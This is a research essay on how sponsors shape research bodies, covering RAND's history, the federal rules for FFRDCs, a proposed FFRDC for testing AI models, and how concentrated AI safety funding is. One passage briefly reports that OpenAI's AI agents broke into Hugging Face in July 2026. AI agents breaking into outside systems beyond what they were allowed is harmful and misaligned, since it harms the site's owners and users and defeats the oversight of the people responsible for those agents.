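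It is unclear which sponsor this finding hurt. Lindsay had asked for the work and may have welcomed the number. But the police were part of the same city government, and they controlled the records and cooperation that any later study would need. Wohlstetter could appeal to LeMay's superiors, who had the power to overrule him. In New York, the police had a union that could fight the mayor in public, and RAND had nobody stronger to appeal to. The case is a partial pass because the finding reached the public, but it did so through a leak, and RAND gave up the recommendations that followed from it.

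The institute's best-known work was a set of models for placing fire companies. One of its rules was that the average distance a fire engine travels in a district varies inversely with the square root of the number of companies available there. For example, closing one company would lengthen the average trip by about 3 percent in a district with 16 available companies, but by about 15 percent in a district of the same size with four. By this measure, closing a company adds least to travel distance where stations are closest together, and in New York those places were often crowded, poor neighborhoods with many fires.

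The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on how many companies are available. If half of the 16 companies are already out fighting fires, closing one lengthens the average trip by 7 percent instead of 3. The average distance also doesn't measure how exhausted the remaining crews are, or how quickly fire spreads in an old tenement. In *The Fires* (2010), the journalist Joe Flood argued that the models rested on poor data and that politics protected better-connected neighborhoods from the cuts, which fell heavily on Black and Puerto Rican areas. RAND's analysts had good technical reasons for their approach, and the city's decline had many causes, so the models can't be blamed for the fires that followed. But the case does poorly on the questions test. A city short of money wanted to know where it could save, and the analysts worked out where. People who lived near the closed stations,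 who were not the client, might have started from a different question.

The institute closed in 1975, when the city was close to bankruptcy. Abraham Beame, who was mayor by then, had earlier been the city's comptroller and had fought Lindsay's spending on outside consultants. Either the city's finances or Beame's opposition could explain the closure, so it is weak evidence on whether anyone was punishing RAND for a finding.

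The New York case is much clearer evidence about survival. RAND lost one client among many and carried on, while the institute, which depended mainly on the city, closed. RAND's total accounts would have shown a diversified organization, even though the institute could not survive without the city. The people most likely to soften a finding about New York worked at the institute.

### The Pentagon Papers

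In 1967 McNamara ordered a secret history of American decisions about Vietnam, the study later known as the Pentagon Papers. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst, worked on it, and RAND kept a copy in Santa Monica. In 1969 Ellsberg began secretly photocopying it with the help of Anthony Russo, who, with Gouré, had written up the Viet Cong interviews. *The New York Times* started publishing excerpts in June 1971.

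OSD's response to the Pentagon Papers leak shows how a sponsor can hurt a research organization without cancelling a contract. Melvin Laird, then Secretary of Defense, ordered the Air Force to take custody of the classified documents at RAND. This put them back under the control of the service that RAND had spent a decade trying to depend on less by finding other clients. Rowen, a friend of Ellsberg's, left RAND's presidency the following year, and the leak is the usual explanation.

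This was a penalty for breaking secrecy rules, not for a research finding, and almost any government would have reacted. It is therefore not a plain failure of the findings test, but it does show a weakness in RAND's new funding. OSD, ARPA, the Air Force and the Atomic Energy Commission had separate budgets, yet RAND could work for any of them only if the government trusted it with secrets, so one security decision could put all of those contracts at risk. The civilian clients did protect RAND from this risk, because a study of schools or health insurance needs no clearance.

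RAND kept its defense work and later told OSD unwelcome things. In 1993 it studied whether gay men and lesbians could serve openly, and found that the armed forces could carry out a policy ending discrimination. The government instead adopted "Don't Ask, Don't Tell", under which the military still discharged people who were open about their sexuality. According to RAND's timeline of its research, the Secretary of Defense asked it to update the study in 2010, so the department evidently did not hold the earlier findings against it.

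### Philip Green's objection

In *Science, Government, and the Case of RAND*, Green (1968) reviewed Smith's book, which credited RAND's success to its partial independence. Green thought that RAND's admirers were looking for independence in the wrong place. *World Politics*, which had asked for the review, almost didn't print it. According to the editors' note published with it, Richard Falk thought the essay belonged in a scholarly journal and Klaus Knorr did not. Four more people read it without settling the matter, so the editors published it and left the journal's readers to judge.

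Green's broader target was pluralism, the theory that power in the United States is safely spread out because many groups compete and check one another. A pluralist would count a research institute that can defy its sponsor and sell its work to others as one more check. In the essay, subtitled *A Singular Pluralism*, Green replied that groups check one another only if they disagree about something important, so several sponsors with the same outlook don't create real pluralism.

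Green wrote that RAND had published no work questioning the basic premises of American Cold War policy, and had sponsored nothing in the growing literature that blamed the United States for part of the conflict. Such views were available and respectable. Green lists critics as different as the columnist Walter Lippmann and the diplomat George Kennan, who rejected some or all of American policy in Europe, and he points to the case for "minimum deterrence", a much smaller nuclear force. RAND's study of bomber bases did challenge the Air Force. But Green thought Wohlstetter's broader argument, published in 1959, made it obvious that RAND's strategists wanted an immense nuclear force with many purposes. They had disagreed with the generals about how to protect the bombers, but had not questioned whether the country needed so many weapons.

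RAND's trustees did not reassure Green. The board included the presidents of two universities, the provost of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the director of a weapons laboratory and a vice president of the Brookings Institution. Smith saw such people as a link to academic life. Green asked whether they brought any viewpoint unique to universities, noting that MIT itself had a retired Air Force general as a vice president. He also cited an internal Air Force study from about 1952, described in Smith's book, which compared RAND to a lawyer and the Air Force to its client, and concluded that RAND should not "represent" more than one of the services. Green remarked that RAND's staff could apparently accept that description, and he evidently thought that scholars should not accept it.

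Secrecy troubled him more. He doubted that a scholar could accept the military's reasons for secrecy and still be a scholar, and he thought classified work should not count as a contribution to knowledge until other people could read it. He was astonished that Smith had dealt with the subject in a footnote.

Green's criticism of RAND's method is the part of his argument most relevant to new clients. RAND presented systems analysis, its technique for comparing the costs and effects of whole programs, as neutral about values. Smith conceded that analysts sometimes made unrealistic assumptions, and he proposed better and more professional analysis as the remedy. Green saw little evidence that professionals, at least in the social sciences, are especially good at avoiding such assumptions. He wanted a method that would generate competing assumptions and call on moral and political judgment, and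 he said RAND's did neither.

Green's example was a study that the Air Force had not paid for. The Ford Foundation paid for most of *The Urban Transportation Problem* (1965), in which a RAND team compared cars with trains and judged trains worse overall. The team left out air travel. Green objected that fast trains can compete with airplanes between cities and cars never can, so the omission hid the best argument for rail. He blamed the method, not the analysts. He wrote that a person had to feel the damage done by cars and planes together before thinking to ask about them together. If he was right, a well-funded, well-meaning new sponsor would get studies with the same blind spots as the old one did.

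Green granted that RAND had done useful work on uncontroversial problems. He called these successes residual benefits, too small to make up for the harm RAND did to American pluralism, and he saw no reason to think that only RAND could have produced them.

Much of this is consistent with the cases above. The institute in New York accepted the city's question and looked for the best answer to it, much as the rail study did. In Vietnam, OSD and the Air Force wanted different answers about bombing, but neither was paying RAND to ask whether the United States should be in the war. Decades later, Chalmers Johnson, a historian of East Asia, went further in a review on the American Empire Project's website. He wrote that RAND's work was mathematical and deductive and rarely drew on research into real societies, and that it wrongly favored military rule in poor countries. That is too harsh as a general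 description, since Zasloff and Donnell abandoned the official line because of what they learned by talking to people.

Green could show that RAND's outlook was narrow, but not that its sponsors were the cause, because his evidence from missing books doesn't show why they were missing. RAND may have discouraged radical critics, or the critics may never have applied. Historians of military science in general have the same difficulty. Hounshell describes a debate about this, in which Paul Forman argued that defense money had changed the content of American physics. Daniel Kevles and Roger Geiger, reviewing a later book that made a similar argument, replied that nobody had shown what path the science would otherwise have taken.

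He also wrote before some of the best evidence against him. In October 1969 six RAND analysts, including Kellen and Ellsberg, publicly called on the United States to withdraw from Vietnam within a year, whatever its allies did. They spoke for themselves and not for RAND, but they worked for a defense contractor and were rejecting the war its clients were fighting. New clients also gave individual researchers more freedom. By 1972 a researcher as tired of Air Force problems as Barlow had been in 1960 would have had plenty of other work to choose from. That freedom was valuable, but it didn't automatically mean that any one client got a more critical study.

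### Did diversification cost RAND its originality?

Prasad and Schneider believe that taking on new clients diminished the quality that had made RAND famous. Clients differed in their standards and in how far they tolerated RAND's freewheeling habits. Every contract took time to negotiate, researchers became harder to schedule, and administrative costs grew. Smaller contracts for particular products also leave much less room than the Air Force's broad contract for research that no client has requested. RAND's output in applied mathematics dwindled to very little from the 1970s and ended in the 1990s, and its work in physics, chemistry and astronomy declined similarly.

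The mechanism is believable, and it implies that the same step can make a research body safer from any one sponsor (the survival test) and less free to choose its questions (the questions test). But that loss of freedom comes from the terms of the contracts. Ten sponsors who each bought broad programs of research would not cause it, though it may be hard to find ten such sponsors.

But the dates don't fit the claim well. Prasad and Schneider themselves date the end of RAND's great period to 1960, when the Air Force was still its main sponsor and the move into social research was years away. RAND had other troubles by then, including the Air Force's shrinking budget and the Senate's attack on *Strategic Surrender*, and it soon lost some of its best analysts to the Kennedy administration. The Defense Department spent less and less on basic research throughout the 1960s, so RAND would probably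 have lost much of the money it could spend freely even if it had stayed loyal to the Air Force.

RAND's success also created rivals. The services and OSD had come to rely on institutes that copied its model, such as the Institute for Defense Analyses and the Center for Naval Analyses, both listed in a passage Hounshell quotes from the historian James Allen Smith. An institute that is one of many looks less original, even if its work is just as good. RAND's founders had also started at an unusually good moment, when computers, game theory and nuclear weapons were new, so they could pioneer fields that were already established when later recruits arrived.

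The answer also depends on what counts as original. RAND's work for domestic clients included the Health Insurance Experiment, which began in the 1970s and gave families insurance plans that required them to pay different shares of their medical bills. RAND describes it as the only experimental study of how such cost-sharing affects people's use of care and their health, though this description comes from RAND's list of its own best work and should be treated with some caution. Still, a large randomized experiment on a question with billions of dollars at stake was bold, and the Air Force would not have paid for it. Diversification probably helped to end RAND's basic science, but it also made some ambitious social research possible.

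### RAND today and the 2023 dispute

RAND says it has gone from one client to thousands. It took in more than $350 million in 2022, according to Prasad and Schneider, and a large part of its money still comes from contracts with the US military. The number of clients is a poor measure of independence, because managers may care less about a thousand small contracts than about one big one. Even after six decades of diversification, losing its defense clients would hurt RAND more than losing any other kind.

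The most recent argument about RAND's independence concerns a private donor. In December 2023, *Politico* reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The order required companies to report to the government on their most powerful models, which fit the donor's concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Some RAND employees told *Politico* that they worried about the organization's objectivity.

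According to *Politico*, RAND's president, Jason Matheny, told his staff that it would be irresponsible for RAND to ignore possible catastrophic risks when policymakers were asking about them. That is a fair defense of studying the subject, but it doesn't answer the worry about selection, because policymakers ask about many dangers and a donor's grants help determine which ones RAND has the staff to study. Matheny had earlier founded a research center at Georgetown University with a large grant from the same donor. Nobody needed to change his views on AI, which may well be right.

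The $15 million is about 4 percent of RAND's 2022 revenue, and a smaller share if RAND spends it over several years. Losing it would barely affect RAND, but the researchers it pays for depend on it, much as the staff of the institute in New York depended on their funding. These researchers' findings are the ones that need checking for sponsor influence, and at least one early result from RAND was not what a donor worried about AI would have hoped for. In January 2024 a RAND team published an experiment in which groups planned a biological attack, some with the help of the AI models of the time and some with only the internet. The plans made with AI were not measurably more workable than the others.

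## What do the rules for federally funded research centers protect against?

RAND runs three federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) for the Pentagon. An FFRDC is a privately run body with a long-term tie to a government sponsor, and special rules require it to be objective and independent. But those rules grew largely out of a dispute over a missile contractor, where the worry was that the contractor might harm the government and other companies.

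### The missile contractor

In 1954 the Air Force hired Ramo-Wooldridge, a new company, to direct the engineering of its first intercontinental missile, the job that RAND had turned down. The company's missile division, which became Space Technology Laboratories (STL), set the specifications and supervised the manufacturers, so it saw both the government's plans and the manufacturers' private technical data. The Air Force therefore barred Ramo-Wooldridge from making missile hardware itself.

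The ban did not cover Thompson Products, a supplier of car and aircraft parts that had financed Ramo-Wooldridge, according to *A History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (1995), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’* (1961) quotes a House committee's finding that Thompson saw Ramo-Wooldridge as its way into new fields of production. The manufacturers knew that the hardware ban was temporary and expected to end up competing with a company that had read their files. In 1958 Thompson and Ramo-Wooldridge merged to form TRW, which kept STL as a wholly owned subsidiary.

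US contracting law calls this an organizational conflict of interest, and STL had both kinds. Its other interests could have biased its advice, for example toward parts that Thompson made, and could have given TRW an unfair advantage over companies whose secrets STL knew. The objection was to STL's position, whether or not STL abused it. Neither account describes a decision in which STL favored those interests, and the missile program did very well. An expert committee had predicted a missile by 1960, and the Air Force launched Atlas successfully before the end of 1957.

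In 1959 the House committee concluded that STL had to become a nonprofit to have any future with the Air Force. TRW didn't want to give STL up, so the Air Force sponsored a new nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation, in June 1960. Aerospace grew from 15 employees after one month to more than 1,700 after six. Three quarters of its staff came from STL, so mostly the same people continued much the same work, but without a parent company that hoped to sell missile parts.

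The change did not make the engineers less dependent on the Air Force. RAND had at least started with a loan from the Ford Foundation, whereas Aerospace got a $5 million advance from the Air Force within days of its founding. The Office of Technology Assessment considers the advance a convenience because Aerospace did not have to raise capital from foundations.

### How the rules took shape

In 1961 Air Force Secretary Zuckert signed a policy for five nonprofits the service had sponsored, including RAND and Aerospace. The second part of Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Nonprofits’* (1961) prints it in full. The nonprofits had to open their business affairs to the Air Force almost as if they belonged to it, and to coordinate with the service before taking on outside work. Trustees had to disclose private interests that conflicted with their duties. In return, the Air Force promised stability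 and allowed fees that could pay for independent research. Zuckert wrote that this much accountability was compatible with freedom of thought on technical matters, but some of the five thought the policy too severe. The policy was probably part of the tighter terms that Collbohm refused the following spring.

President Kennedy had meanwhile asked for a review of government research contracts. A committee led by David Bell, the director of the Bureau of the Budget, published its findings in April 1962. The Bell Report dealt with research centers only in passing, and one of its main recommendations was higher pay for the government's own scientists. But it recognized dependence on the government and dependence on the market as separate dangers. It said nonprofits could have a "degree of independence, both from Government and from the commercial market", if they were "strongly led". Collbohm's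 threat to close RAND that same month supports the condition about leadership.

The centers had no common rules until April 1984, when the White House's procurement policy office issued Policy Letter 84-1. Its provisions included that an FFRDC should get at least 70 percent of its funding from the government, usually with one agency as the main funder. A center that met this standard would almost certainly fail the survival test, because dependence on the sponsor was part of the definition of an FFRDC.

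The Office of Technology Assessment gives 1994 figures for the organizations that ran the Pentagon's ten FFRDCs, from which the shares below follow.

| Organization | Total income, 1994 (millions) | Share from the Defense Department |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Naval Analyses | $50 | 100% |
| Institute for Defense Analyses | $108 | 100% |
| Aerospace Corporation | $379 | 96% |
| Software Engineering Institute | $33 | 91% |
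| Lincoln Laboratory | $328 | 84% |
| Logistics Management Institute | $36 | 83% |
| MITRE | $590 | 76% |
| RAND | $108 | 63% |

RAND's share is the lowest because its three centers are only part of the organization.

A condensed version of the 1984 letter, without the 70 percent figure, went into the government's purchasing rules, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), as section 35.017, *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers*. In 2025 the officials who maintain the FAR began rewriting all of it in plainer language, and they posted a new Part 35 on July 24, according to *New Model Deviation Text Posted* (2025). The rules for these centers are now in Subpart 35.4 (*FAR Overhaul*). Agencies had 30 days to adopt such texts for their own use, ahead of formal rulemaking, according to the National Law Review. A formal proposal covering Part 35 is open for comment until October 19,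 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Revolutionary Trilogy Continues With FAR Simplification*.

Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 35 Crosswalk*, a law firm's comparison of the old and rewritten rules, shows that nearly every duty carried over. One provision is now firmer. The old text said it was "not the Government's intent" that a center use its privileged access to compete with private firms, and the new text says it "must not". In a change that could matter for AI, the new list of outsiders who might hire an FFRDC leaves out for-profit organizations, which the old list included. The omission is not a ban, since the new list only gives examples.

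### The working parts

A written agreement between the agency and the center governs their relationship. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Sponsoring agreements* limits it to five years, though the sponsor can renew it for up to five more at a time. The agreement must state the center's mission, what happens to its assets and savings if the relationship ends, and whether the center may work for anyone else.

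Most of the restrictions on an FFRDC follow from its unusual access to government staff and facilities and to suppliers' proprietary data. The center must be free of organizational conflicts of interest, and it can't manufacture in quantity unless a law allows it. It also can't bid against ordinary companies for federal work, although the ban need not cover its parent's other business. These rules would have dealt with nearly every complaint about STL.

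The limits on outside work are more of a problem for a center that wants to depend less on its sponsor, because the sponsor decides whether the center may take other clients, and which ones. The center may work for another federal agency only when private firms can't supply the work. RAND could diversify because most of its new work lay outside its FFRDCs, but a freestanding center needs its sponsor's permission to do so.

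A sponsor has duties too. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Establishing or changing an FFRDC* requires it to have enough expertise of its own to judge the center's work, and to keep support reasonably steady, "consistent with the agency's need for the FFRDC". That qualification weakens the promise considerably, because the agency decides what it needs. Congress can also override the promise, and has capped total spending at the Pentagon's centers since the 1960s.

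The center must fully disclose its affairs, but only to the sponsor. The FFRDC rules don't give researchers a right to publish. Under Part 35, agencies should share the results of research contracts, subject to secrecy rules, but the agency decides whether to do so.

Before renewing an agreement, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center, whether someone else could do the work, and whether the center is well run. One item in the review is how well the center meets the sponsor's needs, which includes staying objective and independent, responding quickly, and being familiar with what the sponsor wants. The head of the sponsoring agency then decides whether to renew the agreement.

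### Whose independence?

Together, the rules protect the government from a contractor's outside interests much better than they protect researchers from the government. An analyst who secretly owns shares in a missile company has clearly broken them. But an agency that dislikes a report can decide at the next review that its needs have changed, and it would be hard to prove otherwise. Under the objectivity clause, the agency itself judges whether the center has been independent of it. Wanting to keep a sponsor happy isn't an organizational conflict of interest, since that term refers to a center's other interests.

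The Office of Technology Assessment disagreed, writing that a center's reputation as an honest broker depends at least as much on insulation from its customers as on insulation from industry. A government employee could find it hard to criticize equipment that their boss had ordered, whereas an outside analyst has a different employer. The rules can also help researchers deliver bad news. A center with a five-year agreement doesn't have to win its next contract every few months, and without competitive bidding it can't lose work to a more agreeable competitor. Access to secret data also helps, because officers find it harder to dismiss criticism from people who have seen it.

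The Pentagon had tried doing the work in-house. From 1948 a group of about 50 officers and civil servants evaluated weapons for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior military officers. According to *Analytical Support for the Joint Chiefs of Staff* (1979), by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), the group struggled to attract qualified civilians under civil service rules and fell seriously behind. The Pentagon then formed IDA, a private nonprofit, with universities' help to supply the analysts. In 1961 some members of Congress and its auditor, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), suggested that the government could do its own technical management, but the Air Force rejected the idea.

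These arguments show that employing analysts outside the government has advantages, but most of these advantages come from the long contract and the separate employer. RAND had both when it told the Air Force in the 1950s that its bombers were vulnerable, before any government-wide FFRDC rules existed. A better example under the current rules is RAND's 1993 study of gay men and lesbians in the armed forces, which came from one of its FFRDCs. It shows that a center can give unwelcome advice under the rules and keep its sponsor, though one case can't establish that the rules made the difference.

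Sponsors have also used the relationship to get the questions they want studied. In *RAND*, an article about work with the military, RAND's executive vice president describes how its three centers planned their research (Rich 2003). RAND's managers drew up a yearly program with generals and senior officials, and a board approved it. The vice chief of staff of the Air Force chaired one board, his Army counterpart another, and a senior Pentagon acquisition official the third. The officers who commissioned a study helped decide its scope and timing, and commented as it progressed. Rich presents this closeness as a strength, and it probably did make the studies more useful. But the original Project RAND contract had let RAND pick most of its own topics. Researchers working under a process like the later one may still reach unwelcome answers, but they are unlikely to study many questions that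 the sponsor would not have chosen.

### What sponsors did when they were unhappy

The Army's dispute with the Operations Research Office shows that formal autonomy can give a research center little protection from its sponsor. Around 1960 the Army wanted to remove the office's director, Ellis Johnson, but Johns Hopkins University, which ran the office under contract, refused. The two sides agreed to end the contract, and in 1961 the Army set up the Research Analysis Corporation (RAC). A senior member of the old office joked that the initials stood for "Relax and Cooperate". RAC took over the office's staff, research program and leases, and everyone who moved kept the same salary, but Johnson was not among them.

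Whether or not a particular finding caused the quarrel, the university acted as an independent host should, and the Army bypassed it. RAC's independence did not last long either. In the early 1970s the Army told RAC it would no longer support the center as an FFRDC, and replaced it with an in-house agency. RAC sold itself to a private company.

RAND survived a similar threat. After it failed to back the B-70 bomber, its 1961 budget was at first cut in half, to $7 million, but the Pentagon restored the money before the budget went to Congress. The Office of Technology Assessment links this cut to the B-70 more directly than other accounts link the 1959 budget freeze to the bomber. RAND had support elsewhere in the Pentagon, so it did not depend entirely on the people it had annoyed.

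All of this happened before the current rules began in 1984, so it doesn't show that they failed. They might have helped a little, because a sponsor that wants to drop a center must now tell the other agencies that use it and give them a chance to take it over. In 1961, another agency might have taken over Johnson's office under these rules, if one had wanted it. But the rules would not have required the Army to keep paying for the office or to explain its decision to an outsider.

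By 1995, the Pentagon had sponsored more than 70 centers, with a peak of 43 in the early 1960s, but only ten were left. Most of the others carried on in some form without the FFRDC label. The Office of Technology Assessment took the decline as a sign that the Pentagon could weed out centers it no longer needed. That is a fair reading, but the decline also shows how readily sponsors let centers go. We can't tell from the numbers how many of those centers had become unnecessary and how many had merely annoyed their sponsors.

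Official reviews paid more attention to money than to intellectual freedom. A House inquiry in 1964 and 1965 examined Aerospace's salaries, buildings, moving costs and sick leave, but did not try to judge its technical work. The General Accounting Office's 1988 report on the centers was titled *Competition*. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, took a broader view in 1976. It found the centers' work good and their salaries reasonable, called the spending ceilings outdated, and wanted no further controls. Within months, three of the four congressional committees that oversaw the centers' budgets had still acted against them, even though total defense spending was rising. Because the board's praise came from the sponsor's side, it is better evidence that the Pentagon valued the centers than that the centers were willing to annoy it.

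### An FFRDC for AI

A government agency could create an FFRDC to test AI models without a new law. It would have to show that no existing source could do the job, publish a notice at least 90 days ahead, tell the White House science office, and get the agency head's approval. If it used Defense Department money, it would also have to report to Congress and wait 60 days. An agency could instead widen the mission of an existing center, which requires the same basic steps.

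Such a center would be a good answer to the problem STL posed. Suppose a company tests models for several AI labs, sees how each one works, and also sells its own AI products. Each lab could reasonably worry that its secrets were helping a competitor, and the public could reasonably doubt the results. A center that made no products and could not compete with the labs would remove both worries. It would also have to turn down paid work from the labs. The FFRDC rules don't clearly forbid such work, so the sponsoring agreement should forbid it.

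Access would be harder to arrange than it was for Aerospace. The Air Force was the manufacturers' customer, and its contracts with them gave Aerospace the right to see their facilities, staff and information. An agency that buys AI models could require the same access to those models. But if a lab keeps a model for its own use or sells it only to the public, the agency has no purchase contract in which to require access. The center would then need either a law that compels access or the lab's consent. If it relied on consent, it would depend on the lab as it does on a sponsor, because the lab could withdraw that consent.

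Staffing would raise another old problem, conflicts of interest. Aerospace hired mostly from the company it replaced, and an AI center would probably have to recruit from AI labs, because they employ many of the people who know how the models work. New employees might own shares in a lab or hope to return to one. The 1961 Air Force policy partly addressed such conflicts for trustees by requiring them to disclose their interests and step aside from decisions those interests affected. Pay would also be disputed. In 1961 the House Appropriations Committee called the use of nonprofits largely "a subterfuge" to get around government salary scales.

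An FFRDC would still depend on the government. The sponsoring agency might already have bought the model that the center found dangerous, or might answer to an administration that had promised not to slow the industry down. The agency could then do to the center what the Army did to Johnson's office, at the latest when the five-year agreement ran out.

A privately funded AI safety institute could copy many of the rules by contract, without the legal status. It could refuse to sell AI products or consult for labs. It could also ask its main donor for a five-year agreement, with a reserve fund and a plan for winding down if the donor left. But no donor could give it the access to models that an FFRDC might get through government contracts.

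The institute should also copy a deal that went further than the standard rules. When the University of Rochester took over the Center for Naval Analyses in 1967, it insisted that 23 percent of the center's budget go to research the center initiated itself. The Navy also accepted wider distribution of the center's studies. For an AI institute with a budget of $10 million, the same share would provide $2.3 million a year for questions its donor had not asked. Reserving money this way is a much more direct way to pass the questions test than a general promise of independence. However, the deal did not give Rochester permanent control. In 1983 the Navy held a competition and gave the contract to the Hudson Institute, whose founder, Herman Kahn, had left RAND complaining that it was becoming a captive of its client.

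Such a contract should also give the institute the right to publish without the donor's approval, and someone the donor doesn't appoint should judge whether the institute's work has stayed independent. These two changes would make the contract stronger than the federal model. A donor could still decline to renew, but if it had to give two years' notice, researchers who upset it would at least have time to finish the work and look for other money.

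## Would more funders make AI safety research more independent?

Two years' notice helps researchers who have upset a donor only if they can find another one. AI safety has one very large funder and about ten smaller ones, so an obvious remedy is to recruit more. More money is coming, but a growing part of it is from shares in the AI labs that much of the research is supposed to examine.

### How concentrated is the money?

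Manifund, an online grantmaking platform, compiles the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest of who pays for AI safety work. Manifund warns that many of the figures are best guesses from public information. Some money appears twice, such as when Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organization that now makes its own grants. The mid-2026 edition gives these figures for funders other than AI labs and governments, and the shares are calculated from them.

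| Funder | 2025 (millions) | Share | 2026 forecast (millions) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 | 74% | $1,000 | 56% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 | 11% | $350 | 20% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | 0% | $250 | 14% |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 | 6% | $100 | 6% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 | 6% | $30 | 2% |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 | 2% | $20 | 1% |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | 0% | $20 | 1% |
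| Manifund | $6 | 1% | $6 | Under 1% |
| BlueDot Impact | $0 | 0% | $4 | Under 1% |
| Total | $541 | | $1,780 | |

The table leaves out two small funds, worth about $13 million a year together, for which the bulletin has only one figure each.

The forecasts are rough. Manifund got Longview's by doubling the amount Longview had moved by June, and the OpenAI Foundation's is an estimate based on its grants so far and its plans for the year. Only some of the foundation's money will pay for AI safety research. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba lists four areas for the program he runs there: engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people, and the safety of AI models. Coefficient's $400 million also includes grants from a fund for catastrophic risks in general.

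Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate change in 2023, about 20 times what they spent on AI safety in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024. Manifund's total for 2025 is near the bottom of that range, so the bulletin may be missing some donors.

A standard measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of each funder's share. The sum is 1 if a single funder supplies everything, and 0.1 if ten funders supply equal amounts. For 2025 the sum is 0.57, of which Coefficient's share contributes 0.55. The forecast for 2026 is 0.38. The money was about as concentrated in 2025 as if 1.8 equal funders had supplied it, and the equivalent number in the 2026 forecast is 2.6.

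If the forecasts are right, funding for the field as a whole is therefore diversifying quickly, though an individual grantee's may not be. In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in two outside groups to analyze the attack. One was Redwood Research, which had received a $36 million grant from Coefficient in November 2025, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Coefficient had also helped Redwood get started. The new funders make Redwood more secure only if one of them would replace a grant of that size.

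### Money from AI company shares

The earlier donors made their fortunes outside AI. According to Observer's *How A.I.’s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026), Moskovitz co-founded Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, co-founded Skype. A report that embarrassed an AI lab would have done little damage to either man's fortune.

The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, holds 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion in March 2026, and planned to give away at least $1 billion that year, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). A safety finding that lowered OpenAI's value by 1 percent would cost the foundation about $1.3 billion, more than the $1 billion minimum it planned to give. Zaremba, whose program would pay for independent tests of AI models, is also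 a co-founder of OpenAI. He may run the program fairly, but a grantee that found a serious flaw in OpenAI's models would be reporting it to a sponsor with a very large financial interest in the company.

Many more people will be giving away Anthropic money. The company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and the company plans to put 5 percent of its shares into a new public benefit fund, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. But many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable, as Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out. The shares also fell below the offer price within days.

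This money can change the field without making the concentration figures look bad. Suppose that all of Longview's growth in 2026, $290 million, comes from people who work at AI labs. Together with the OpenAI Foundation's $250 million, AI company shares would supply $540 million, or 30 percent of the forecast total, up from none in 2025 on the same simplified assumptions. If that $540 million counts as one source, the Facebook fortune as another, and Lightcone Commons is credited to Tallinn, one of its first backers, the sum of squares is 0.41, still well below 0.57.

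Concentration has fallen even with the money grouped by where it came from. The calculation doesn't account for the sources' interests, so the result falls when any second big source joins the first. The new source here is OpenAI stock, which would hardly matter for malaria research but could make the sponsor problem worse for research on whether OpenAI's models are dangerous.

The older donors aren't entirely separate from the labs either. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and KSL reports that he and Tuna moved their stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both men have a lot to gain or lose from AI. Counting their money with the labs' shares reverses the trend.

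| Grouping | 2025 | 2026 forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Each organization separately | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| By source of wealth, with AI company shares as one source | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| The same, with Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn added to the AI group | 0.66 | 0.80 |

The last row overstates the problem, since both men were rich before Anthropic existed and could keep giving if it failed. Moving a stake into a nonprofit also removes the personal gain, though some interest remains because the nonprofit presumably has more to give away when the company does well.

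Dependence on AI shares also creates a financial risk, separate from bias. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of the leading labs is coming to depend on the labs' valuations. Chen, who founded Manifund, asked several people how likely the labs were to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One of them passed on an AI model's estimate of 10 percent, but would have guessed higher. In the hypothetical above, such a fall would remove $432 million, about a quarter of the field's funding.

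Another of Chen's commenters suggested that this might be fine, since safety funding would be much less useful in a world where AI had crashed. That is plausible if a technical dead end caused the crash. But a disaster caused by an AI model could also bring the shares down, and then the money would run out when people most wanted the research.

### The case for several large funders

The best argument for more funders is that a grantee is more independent if another funder could replace its main donor. Many AI safety groups have had no one who could take over if their main donor left, since Coefficient has usually given several times more than anyone else. By this standard, a second funder the size of Coefficient would do more for independence than a Coefficient twice as large, even though the total money would be the same. A group that one funder turned down could go to the other, and each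 funder might catch the other's mistakes.

Coefficient agrees that it needs correcting. It admits it was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more worthwhile. It says it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a smaller fund with several donors, had been paying for such work in the meantime. Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, also turns down some grants that Coefficient thinks are outstanding. For example, some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy may not suit Good Ventures. This is direct evidence for the questions test, because the sponsor's own adviser has named work it would like done that the sponsor will not fund.

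Coefficient Giving reports that many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. If a group sets that limit just under half, each dollar from someone else allows it to accept roughly another dollar from Good Ventures. If the limit is one third, each outside dollar allows only 50 cents.

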